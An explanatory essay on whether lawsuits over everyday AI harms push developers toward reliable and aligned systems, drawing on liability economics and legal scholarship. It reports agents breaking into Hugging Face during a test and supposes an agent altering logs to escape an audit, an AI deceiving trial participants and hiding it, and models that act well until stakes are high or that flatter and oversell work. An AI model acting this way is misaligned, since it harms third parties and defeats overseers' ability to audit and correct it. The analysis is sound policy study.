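# Whether lawsuits over ordinary AI harms push developers to build reliable and aligned systems

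## How liability is supposed to change what a developer builds

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm one wrongly causes, which victims enforce by suing. In the past few years, people have begun to sue companies that build or deploy AI systems, mostly over everyday harms. Some writers on AI safety think these suits also bear on a larger danger, that a company will knowingly release a misaligned AI, one that tends to act against what its developers or users intend. The question is whether a company would still release such an AI if doing so would cost it money in court.

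The harms in these suits are sub-catastrophic, which here means small enough that the party responsible could pay for them in full. One is the death of a 16-year-old boy who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide for months before he killed himself, and whose family sued OpenAI (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). Another is a false accusation, such as the sexual assault claims that Google's Bard chatbot allegedly made about the activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*). A third is a shop's chatbot promising a customer a refund that the shop's policy rules out.

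The most a developer could pay in damages is uncertain. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the law professor Gabriel Weil said that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. That would cover roughly a thousand deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt with most of the damages unpaid.

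### The legal terms

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey by a Harvard scholar of law and economics, describes the two basic liability rules. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court requires, a standard called due care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

Product liability covers harm from defective products. US courts hold firms strictly liable for many defects, but Shavell (2002) points out in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that a test of reasonableness still applies in two kinds of claim. In a design-defect claim, every unit has the same danger, and the claimant argues that the firm could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant argues that the firm could have warned of a risk at reasonable cost but did not. Both suit AI models better than the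 classic claim that a single unit was badly made, because every copy of a model comes from the same training.

Whatever the liability rule, the claimant must also prove that the defendant's conduct or product caused the harm. Courts generally do not impose liability for harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

Compensatory damages aim to leave the claimant as well off as if the injury had never happened. Courts can add punitive damages, but US law reserves them for malice or recklessness, Weil notes, and the Constitution limits their ratio to the compensatory award. A company that knew its model was dangerous and released it anyway would be more likely to be found malicious or reckless than one that didn't know. Many suits end in a settlement instead of an award. The defendant pays an agreed sum, the claimant drops the case, and no court rules on who was at fault.

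None of this law mentions AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) regards that as a strength and argues that such general rules can govern new technology without new statutes. The Delaware judge in Starbuck's case took a similar approach at first, letting the suit proceed on ordinary defamation precedents and leaving the novel questions for later.

### Section 230

An American defendant may be immune from suit before any of these rules apply. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. The immunity does not cover information that the provider itself developed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024).

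A chatbot's answer looks like the provider's own material, since no user wrote it. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, takes that view. The counterargument is that a model only reworks text that other people wrote. This argument is strongest when the AI works like a search engine and pulls quotes or snippets from its sources. A legal expert quoted in Fortune (2025) thinks immunity often still applies in those cases.

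Courts have not settled whether Section 230 immunity covers a platform's use of AI. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey of the rulings by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a federal court in northern California that kept the immunity for a platform using AI to moderate posts. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the same court's refusal of immunity in *Bouck v. Meta*, where victims of a stock fraud alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated the text and images of the scammers' advertisements. The plaintiffs still lost, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, so a company can be denied the immunity and still pay nothing.

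OpenAI has invoked Section 230 immunity in the suit over the 16-year-old's death. But the law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that many of the first chatbot cases rest on product liability, negligence or defamation claims that do not depend on the statute. A company that tries the defence and fails may also spend a long time in court. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises a decision by the federal appeals court for the western states that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal of the immunity. Cope worries about the expense for services that host other people's speech. The same expense adds to deterrence by giving companies another reason to avoid being sued.

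### The deterrence model

In Shavell's economic model, a firm chooses a level of care, x. More care costs more but makes an accident less likely. The firm picks the level that minimises the cost of care plus the payments it expects to make for harm. If it always pays for the harm it does, it minimises B(x) + p(x)·H, where B(x) is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of harm and H is the size of the harm.

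Injurers sometimes escape, however, because the victim cannot identify them or because a suit would cost more than it is worth. If q is the chance that the firm ends up paying once the harm has happened, the firm minimises

B(x) + q·p(x)·H

A firm's expected liability is the chance that it will have to pay multiplied by the amount. The firm keeps spending more on care as long as each additional dollar reduces its expected liability by more than a dollar.

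Shavell gives an example with a harm of 100 and three levels of care, in which payment is certain. The last column below uses the same figures with a one-half chance of payment.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Firm's total cost, q = 1 | Firm's total cost, q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 10 |

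A firm that always pays for the accidents it causes takes moderate care, which is also the level that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions to society. High care would prevent a few more accidents, but it costs 3 more than moderate care and saves only 2. Liability is attractive as a policy because it leads the firm to the right level of care without anyone in government having to know what that level is. If the firm pays only half the time, its cheapest option is to take no care.

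The same arithmetic applies to a developer considering a $40,000 precaution, such as an extra round of testing on how a chatbot responds to users in crisis. Suppose the testing would cut the chance of a $10 million harm from 1.0% to 0.4%. Expected harm falls from $100,000 to $40,000, so a firm that is sure to pay for the harm saves $60,000 and buys the testing. If only half of such harms lead to payment, the firm saves $30,000 and skips the testing, even though it would prevent just as much harm. In this example, the firm stops buying the testing when q, the probability that a harm leads to payment, drops below two-thirds.

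Because injurers sometimes escape suit, Shavell proposes multiplying damages by the inverse of the chance that they will pay. If that chance, q, is one-half, an award of $20 million in each successful case would bring the saving back to $60,000. Punitive damages could therefore serve a purpose other than punishment, but a court would have to estimate how many similar cases never reached it.

Legal fees push a firm to take more care than the formula implies, because an accident that leads to a suit costs it H plus its own defence. Uncertainty about how a court will judge its conduct can have a similar effect. In a second example with slightly different figures, Shavell supposes that courts often misjudge how careful a firm was. The law requires only moderate care, but once the risk of a mistaken finding is included, moderate care has an expected cost of 6.3 and high care 5.45, so the firm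 chooses high care. AI developers could well be in that position because they have few precedents to go by, though Shavell adds that errors which mostly favour defendants would have the opposite effect.

Shavell separates the decision about how careful to be from the decision whether to release the model at all, and the choice of liability rule matters a great deal for the second. In a hypothetical case, a release would earn $3 million after the cost of every reasonable precaution but still carry a 5% chance of a $100 million harm, an expected loss of $5 million. Under strict liability, a firm that is sure to pay for the harm holds the model back. Under negligence, the firm has met the standard of care and owes nothing, so it releases the model, unless a court would consider the release itself careless. If the firm expects to pay only half the time, it releases the model under strict liability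 too, because its expected liability of $2.5 million is less than the $3 million it would earn.

Customers can supply some of the pressure that courts do not. Shavell shows that if buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, they pay less for the riskier ones, and firms take the right amount of care even without liability. If buyers cannot tell one firm's risk from another's, a firm gains nothing in the market from being safer, so liability has to supply the incentive. Weil is concerned with bystanders who never bought the product. Liability is needed for them too, because the price leaves out their injuries.

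These results hold only under strong assumptions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several, including well-informed, rational firms and courts that work as intended. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds several departures from them in the AI industry, including a race for market share and overconfident founders. Some firms may also be judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay the full damages their conduct might bring. Such a firm pays at most what it owns, however large H is. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear plant's owner considering an extra concrete shell that would matter only in a catastrophic rupture. The rupture would ruin the owner with or without the shell, so the owner has little financial reason to build it. Sub-catastrophic harms avoid this problem by definition, and ordinary liability has its best chance of working on them.

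### Reliability and alignment

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do across the situations it is used in. Semafor reported that, after a suit over a user's death, OpenAI said ChatGPT's safeguards, such as referring people to helplines, "work best in common, short exchanges" and can become less reliable in long ones. By OpenAI's account, the chatbot had roughly the right behaviour but did not maintain it.

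Alignment concerns whether a system acts as its developers and users intend, and a very capable system can still be misaligned. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects to calling the agents "rogue" because they did literally what the task asked, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. That is a fair point about the instructions, but it is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. An agent that attacks a third party to reach its goal is misaligned even if it succeeds.

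A system can be misaligned without having done anything wrong yet. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and a misaligned disposition stays latent until those conditions come up in use. For example, a bookkeeping agent might reconcile a company's accounts without error for a year, but be disposed to alter the logs if an audit were about to cut its task short. If no audit has come, the agent is misaligned but reliable by any measure the customer has, and the customer cannot tell it from an agent that would leave the logs alone.

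The deterrence model can work for an unreliable product because the errors recur, customers complain, and a few of them sue, so the developer can estimate what a fix would save. The bookkeeping agent has harmed nobody, so nobody has a claim. Its disposition affects the developer's calculations only if the developer suspects it and estimates the damage it might do.

The developer could look for the problem before release, for instance by staging audits in a test environment. Negligence gives it a mixed incentive to do so. Shavell warns that a firm may pass up a chance to reduce a risk if it believes that courts would never learn the chance existed, and starting the research can create evidence of that chance. If the developer runs a staged audit and sees the logs change, a claimant could use the record of that test as evidence against it. Under strict liability, the firm owes the same compensation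 whether or not it looked, so a test that leads to a fix is worth paying for if someone could trace the damage to the agent.

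## The argument that lawsuits already push towards safer systems

The hopeful view of these lawsuits is that a company which only wants to stay out of court will release fewer misaligned systems, even if nobody there has given misalignment a thought. It rests on four premises:

1. Courts make developers pay for ordinary harms.
2. The cost is large enough, and comes early enough, to affect what developers build.
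3. Making the system more reliable is the cheapest way to avoid the cost.
4. The work that makes a system reliable also removes misaligned dispositions, or exposes them before release.

Legal scholars mainly defend the argument's first two premises. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the third and come closest to the fourth in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay arguing that companies and regulators can manage AI much as they managed earlier technologies.

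### Courts make developers pay

Dickinson argues that general rules can govern AI even in defamation cases, where no person wrote the words, because defamation law never required a human author. Liability depends on whether the defendant published the statement and was at fault. He cites a 1983 Georgia case on libel liability for a phone book that printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, a developer is liable if a defective design led to the false statement, or if the company learned of the statement and kept publishing it.

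Dickinson finds self-driving cars harder. Suppose a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause could be a coding choice, poor training data or several subsystems interacting, and the victim may be unable to show that anyone was careless. Dickinson suggests that courts could hold the maker strictly liable for physical injuries. They could also use *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. It proved useful in the litigation over Toyotas that suddenly accelerated. But he would also accept leaving the rules alone, in which case a victim who can't prove fault gets nothing from the maker and has to rely on private insurance. Existing law may well be able to resolve every AI accident, but in some cases the developer owes nothing.

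Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), worry less about how opaque the models are, because a court can ask whether a developer behaved reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing how the model reached its decision. But they reject a single rule for all AI, and would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a new statute depending on the use and the type of harm.

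Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more cautious about what the law covers today. Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury. If a developer's carelessness leads an AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim, because the law seldom imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan urges judges to close that gap.

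AI harms are at least easier to trace than some others. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, contrasts them with climate damage, which nobody can trace to a particular ton of carbon dioxide. The lawsuits over deaths, made-up accusations and chatbots' false promises are the best test of how often developers pay. The rules of proof determine which victims go uncompensated.

### The cost is large and early enough

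A Lawfare article on tort law and frontier AI argues that the prospect of adverse judgments or costly settlements can lead companies to adopt safer practices. Whether it does depends on how much they would have to pay and when. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, an essay from the think tank AEI, describes advantages of letting rules emerge from individual disputes but acknowledges that litigation is slow and expensive.

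Even if courts are slow, the prospect of lawsuits could influence developers early. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a manufacturer that expects to be sued has a reason to test its product and add precautions before launch. US law can also require a seller to warn of dangers that it discovers later, so testing a model once may not be enough. A developer could be liable even when another company built the final product, because courts can hold the maker of a defective component liable. Sharkey thinks they could treat a foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath many products, as a component.

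Sharkey doesn't expect lawsuits alone to make AI systems safe. Her model is the American system for drugs and medical devices, in which the Food and Drug Administration reviews a product before sale and lawsuits reveal risks that appear only once many people use it. AI had no equivalent reviewer when she wrote, and she saw product liability partly as a stopgap that would give regulators the information they need to write good rules.

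Ramakrishnan cites research which found that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose in court. That research consists of two works from 1983 and 1993 on corporate offenders and criminal fraud, so it is only a rough guide to how an AI company would react to a lawsuit over a chatbot. More direct evidence of what lawsuits cost developers would come from comparing awards and settlements with their revenues, and from what insurers charge to cover AI risks and which ones they refuse to cover.

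### Customers and courts press in the same direction

Reputation matters most when the injured person is a customer, because the company then loses sales as well as paying damages. In the earlier example, a developer skipped $40,000 of chatbot testing because only half of the harms led to payment, so the testing would save it just $30,000. Suppose each harm also drives away customers worth $2 million in profit, whether or not anyone sues. The testing cuts the chance of the harm by 0.6 percentage points, so it saves another $12,000 in lost profit. The combined saving of $42,000 justifies the testing, though neither saving would be enough alone.

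Lawsuits can also reveal information about a product's safety that customers would not otherwise learn. Claimants' lawyers have reason to investigate what a company knew and which precautions it skipped, and Ramakrishnan points to evidence that private litigators' investigations have helped to start car recalls. Claims against a developer's business customers can put pressure on the developer too. If a shop has to honour a refund that its chatbot invented, it loses money and may stop using the developer's product.

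Trout's survey of the economics gives less reason to think that lawsuits add much where customers already press for safety. Some studies find that increased liability has little or no effect on product safety. Competition doesn't always help either. When safety research has a large upfront cost, more competitors leave each firm with fewer sales to spread that cost over, so each has less reason to invest. A good reputation also becomes a weaker incentive as more firms enter the market.

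Customers put less pressure on developers when the person harmed is not a user, such as someone a chatbot falsely accuses. Users may never learn that the accusation was false, and if they do, they have less reason to object because it was not about them.

### Reliability is the cheapest way to avoid the cost

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason AI stays under human control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They want regulation where market forces fall short, and list liability as one form it could take.

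Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they think safety helped cause commercial success. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, had the best safety outcomes. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, had worse outcomes and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber eventually sold it. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but it was still unclear when they wrote how much these would hurt the company.

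That is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and they attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence. A regulator made that decision, and a US company needs no licence to release a chatbot. Caution also caused delay. Semafor reported in 2025 that Google, Waymo's sister company, had taken so long over a mass commercial rollout because it understood the risk of accidents. A chatbot developer competing for users might not accept such a delay. Even with this caution, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in 2025 after repeated collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

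Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as an example of the opposite outcome. A car crash is fairly easy to blame on the product, and it damages the company's reputation at once. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds cause, and companies arguably neglected safety while they competed for attention. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some AI applications to resemble transport and others social media. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong price is more like the first kind, while one that gradually makes a lonely user more dependent on it is more like the second.

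Even where blame is easy to assign, improving the model may not be the developer's cheapest response. Sharkey uses the legal idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most easily prevent a harm, to argue that the developer will often be the right defendant. But the developer could respond by adding a warning, blocking a whole topic, or settling each case as it comes. It could also put controls around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures such as monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that halt an operation when it crosses a safety threshold. These can make the whole product more reliable without changing the model. The changes that defendants made after the chatbot suits began therefore deserve as much attention as the verdicts.

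### From reliable products to aligned models

If the first three premises are true, developers sell more reliable products and fewer people get hurt. That is valuable in itself, and it is enough to support the legal scholars' case for liability. But a product can be reliable and still misaligned, like the bookkeeping agent that would alter its logs to escape an audit. Only the fourth premise connects reliability with misalignment. The work that makes a product reliable might reveal a bad disposition before release, or it might remove the disposition altogether.

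Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to perform reliably in less important jobs long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail there. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

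This is a good argument about systems that misbehave openly. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such behaviour to surface, although the test itself harmed an outside company. A deceptive system is a harder case, because it performs well in the minor jobs and is therefore given more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one." Developers can examine a model's internals, AI can help them detect deception, and safety evaluations of powerful models already look for it.

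Those are reasons to think that developers could detect a deceptive model if they tried, but the argument from lawsuits works only if the fear of ordinary suits makes them try. A developer that wants its customer-service bot to stop inventing refunds can measure invented refunds and train against them without asking what the model would do if it could escape an audit.

If a developer found such a disposition and released the agent anyway, it would risk punitive damages. But Ramakrishnan shares Shavell's worry that liability can discourage a firm from looking for risks, and expects it to discourage disclosure as well. That is a serious problem when the public depends on developers to discover those risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or neutral experts must have the power to check that developers are looking for them.

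The idea that reliability work removes misaligned dispositions has less support. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment training with reducing harmful and biased outputs, but they find it brittle against deliberate misuse. They would put the main defences against misalignment outside the model, in better cybersecurity and protected infrastructure. They also rely on this premise less than someone who fears a catastrophe would have to. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. If their outside defences held, a misaligned model might do little damage, but the company would still have released a misaligned model.

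Cases of misconduct by AI agents show which bad dispositions developers' testing caught before release and which it missed. Researchers need experiments to learn whether reliability work removes those dispositions. They can train away a visible failure and then test the model under conditions that the training did not cover.

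## The argument that lawsuits correct only the harms courts can see

Sceptics accept that a lawsuit can make a company fix the failure it was sued over, but doubt that such fixes do much to stop the release of misaligned models. They give three separate reasons. The weak-pressure claim is that payouts are too small, late or uncertain to change what developers do. The selection claim is that lawsuits remove only behaviour that leaves evidence. The distortion claim is that companies respond with disclaimers, refusals, contract terms and secrecy instead of better systems.

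The three claims call for different remedies. Larger and faster awards would address the claim that lawsuits put only weak pressure on developers. They would do nothing about harms that never reach a court, and they would give developers more reason to keep harms out of court as well as more reason to prevent them.

### Payouts that are too small, late or uncertain

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that a claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment. Most viable claims settle first, so courts produce few rulings from which developers can learn how much care they owe. Suing is also harder when a harm is spread over many victims or several jurisdictions. The paper concludes that even a perfectly calibrated liability regime would "significantly under-deter" harmful behaviour.

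Some victims can hardly sue. People often ask an AI for legal advice because they lack the money or expertise to get it elsewhere, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that they would need the same money and expertise to sue over bad advice. Many companies selling AI legal advice are young and have little money, so even a moderate judgment could exceed what they own.

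*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) addresses the delays by arguing that companies respond to the expectation of liability, which legislatures could create by setting clear rules before the early cases finish.

Business customers may also push developers to make AI safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to competing firms. The firms bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay higher fees for a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to earn those fees. More competition among the firms generally raises that investment. However, the main model leaves out rival providers, which might attract the same firms with a cheaper or more capable AI.

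### Harms that leave no evidence

Even large, prompt awards correct only the harms that somebody notices and sues over. A developer that trains its model to reduce complaints will get a model that causes fewer complaints. Whether the model also does less harm depends on how many harms lead to a complaint.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, treats this as a market failure. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Many of the harms fall on third parties, such as people whose likenesses appear in sexual images without their consent. The report leaves open whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims may struggle to link a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk.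 Responsibility is also split among the model's developer, the application's developer, the deployer and the user.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument with a formal model, in which a company decides how much to spend on verifying its AI's work. The company pays the whole cost of verification but captures only a fraction of the benefit to society, so it verifies too little. That fraction falls towards zero when liability is weak or harms are diffuse and delayed. For example, suppose the cost of verification rises with the square of the amount done, while each extra unit is worth the same to society. A company that captures a tenth of the benefit will then do a tenth of the verification that would be best for society.

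The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the public hears about a small and unrepresentative set of AI harms, mainly those that companies cannot hide. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Want to win the AGI race solve alignment* similarly argues that developers must solve some safety problems before they can sell a product, but have no such commercial reason to solve others, which are often more speculative.

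Some informal evidence of this pattern comes from everyday use. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that AI models do sloppy work and oversell it. Its author suspects that these problems are more common on difficult, hard-to-check tasks, which make up much of the author's own work. The selection claim predicts this, but it is one user's impression, and models may simply make more mistakes on harder tasks.

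### Avoiding the payment instead of the harm

In the deterrence model, safety work makes a harm less likely or smaller. According to the distortion claim, it is often cheaper to lower q, the chance of having to pay for the harm.

In the earlier example, $40,000 of testing cuts the chance of a $10 million harm from 1.0% to 0.4%. If four in five such harms lead to payment, the testing lowers the developer's expected payments by $48,000, so the developer buys it. Now suppose that for $5,000 its lawyers can draft a contract clause that halves the chance of payment.

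| What the developer buys | Cost of measures | Expected liability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Testing | $40,000 | $32,000 | $72,000 |
| Clause | $5,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| Both | $45,000 | $16,000 | $61,000 |

The developer now buys the clause and skips the testing, which leaves its users worse off than if the clause had not been available. If damages were twice as high, the cheapest option would be to buy the clause and also do the testing. This kind of distortion is therefore a reason to restrict such clauses or raise damages, but a poor reason to give up on lawsuits.

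Clauses like this are standard in software. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that developers offer software "as-is" and disclaim all liability in contracts that customers cannot negotiate. Courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago but have allowed them for software. But the clause does not protect a developer against a bystander whom its chatbot falsely accuses, because the bystander never agreed to the contract.

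Refusals are harder to judge. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide might lead to fewer lawsuits, but it would also turn away people it could have referred to a helpline.

The fear of creating evidence for claimants could discourage research into risks and, as Ramakrishnan shows, even favour a more dangerous kind of release. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used it in an attack. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, the victims may never be able to prove which model the hacker used. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would not solve this problem. Under negligence, the developer at least has to consider that a jury might find the riskier release careless.

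But a company also needs records to defend itself. In its answer to the suit over the 16-year-old's death, OpenAI cited the testing it had done before releasing the model, including tests related to users' mental health. A developer that had avoided testing could not have made that argument.

Cybersecurity is a useful precedent because companies have faced lawsuits over stolen data since the early 2000s. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study that put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, slightly more than it spent on detecting and investigating the breach. Companies bought insurance against these costs. The insurers helped them limit their liability, for instance by bringing in lawyers early to keep information from claimants, but did little to improve the companies' security. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and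 Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly and perhaps to require "symbolic safeguards".

The law professor Ryan Calo draws the opposite lesson from computer security. He told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that negligence law has pushed companies towards stronger security testing and controls and can do the same for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff make a more detailed case, but it is mostly about insurers and does not establish how secure companies would have been if nobody could sue them.

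### Four cases

A damages suit works best when the victim knows about the harm, can trace it to a particular system and a failing of its maker, and is suing someone who can pay. Four cases meet those conditions to very different degrees.

| Case | Visible? | Traceable? | Payable? | Can a damages suit reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Yes | Often, through chat records | Yes | Yes |
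| Flattery slightly worsens millions of decisions | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Hardly ever |
| A model behaves well until a high-stakes opportunity | Not beforehand | Not beforehand | Depends on the damage | Only afterwards |
| A harm is too large for anyone to pay | Yes | Perhaps | No | Only up to what the company owns and its insurance covers |

Suits over self-harm are already under way. Axios reported that by August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Families of those who died may have trouble proving what caused the death, but they know they have suffered a loss and whom to sue.

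Flattery is different because each loss is so small. If a chatbot's flattery makes ten million decisions $5 worse each, the total loss is $50 million, but nobody will sue over $5, and few people would know they had lost it. The developer may not know either. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which training models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing users' false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

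Victims can sometimes pool small claims in a class action, as they did over data breaches. But many of those victims knew about the theft only because California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell them. People whose chatbot agreed with a bad idea get no comparable notice. A legislature could make some hidden harms visible, though it is hard to see what a company would disclose about a chatbot's flattery.

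Damages also don't cover some harms that a developer contributes to indirectly. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a developer that publishes technical details that help its rivals catch up. The leading companies then rush and take less care, and one of them releases a harmful system. A court is unlikely to make the first developer pay for the resulting harm.

The model that waits for an opportunity is like the bookkeeping agent described earlier, but with more at stake. Testing before release might not reveal its disposition, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

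Ramakrishnan uses figures to show how badly the incentive fails when a harm is too large for anyone to pay for. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance of the catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A $50 million programme cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so moving from the basic to the middle programme would save it $25 million in expected losses for an extra $40 million, and it stays with the basic one. If the developer had to count the full $200 billion, the most expensive programme would easily be the best, since it reduces the expected harm to $200 million, compared with $2 billion under the basic programme.

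Negligence gives the developer somewhat more reason to spend, because a jury might excuse a company that had taken great care. After a disaster, however, either rule could make things worse. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruin might take even bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive. Weil would deal with uninsurable risks earlier, by adding punitive damages when a smaller harm nearly became a disaster.

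### Whether small and large failures share a cause

Optimists first reply that an AI's dangerous disposition may cause small harms before it causes a large one. Weil imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The participants become ill and sue. Their lawsuit is over a harm the developer can pay for, but it exposes a misaligned AI whose willingness to deceive could have done far more damage if the AI had held a more powerful position.

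If failures usually develop like this, lawsuits can address more harms than the table suggests. Weil admits that the cheapest way to prevent harms that developers can pay for might do little about uninsurable ones, but he sees no strong reason to expect that. The selection claim provides a reason. After the trial, the developer could stop the AI from contacting participants, which would prevent another such lawsuit without changing the AI's tendency to deceive. The optimists' argument therefore requires both that the harms share a cause and that developers fix that cause instead of the symptom.

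Two kinds of evidence would help decide the matter. Researchers could compare many models to see whether those that flatter users or oversell their work are also more likely to deceive people when they have much to gain from it. They could also train a visible fault out of one copy of a model, leave another copy alone, and test both in high-stakes situations that the training never covered. If the trained copy behaved better in those situations, the optimists would have good evidence that the training had fixed the underlying cause. If it lost only the visible fault, that would support the selection claim. The tests would have to be realistic enough that the models did not recognise them as tests, and experiments on training and dispositions have only partly met that standard.

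### The complaint that liability deters too much

Another objection, and one that suits the AI industry, is that lawsuits slow down useful products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s made it hard for American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment to afford insurance, or even to find it. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms, and some critics call the system a "lottery". Only about half of the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. Ball acknowledges that later reforms made the system more predictable.

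Overdeterrence is possible even if courts make no mistakes. Suppose a model would earn its developer $200 million, bring other people $1 billion in benefits and cause $300 million in harm. Strict liability would keep it off the market, although its release would bring society a net gain of $900 million. Weil would rather subsidise such benefits directly than let developers escape paying for the harm, and notes that Congress already spends billions on AI subsidies.

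Ball proposes protecting developers from suits over their customers' misuse of AI if the developers accept oversight by government-approved private bodies. But if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people online, Ball writes, the company "could and likely should face tort liability". Ball and the supporters of liability therefore disagree less about misaligned models than their general positions suggest.

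## The proposal to add punitive damages for near misses

Weil's clinical-trial AI is part of a larger proposal to change the law, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would change two rules so that developers pay for that risk in the smaller cases that reach court.

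### Two gaps in the law

To win a negligence case, a claimant must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. That is hard when, as Weil said on AXRP, nobody knows how to build safe systems. Courts also ask narrow questions. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks about speeding, drinking and texting, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a developer should have released a poorly understood model at all.

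In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the standard testing on a model, but someone gets around its safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Product liability would not help much, because design-defect claims also depend on a test of reasonableness.

Weil would therefore apply strict liability through the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. This doctrine already covers uncommon activities that carry large risks even when people are careful, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil thinks courts could add the training and release of some advanced models without departing far from precedent, but he doubts they will until someone persuades them that the risk is real.

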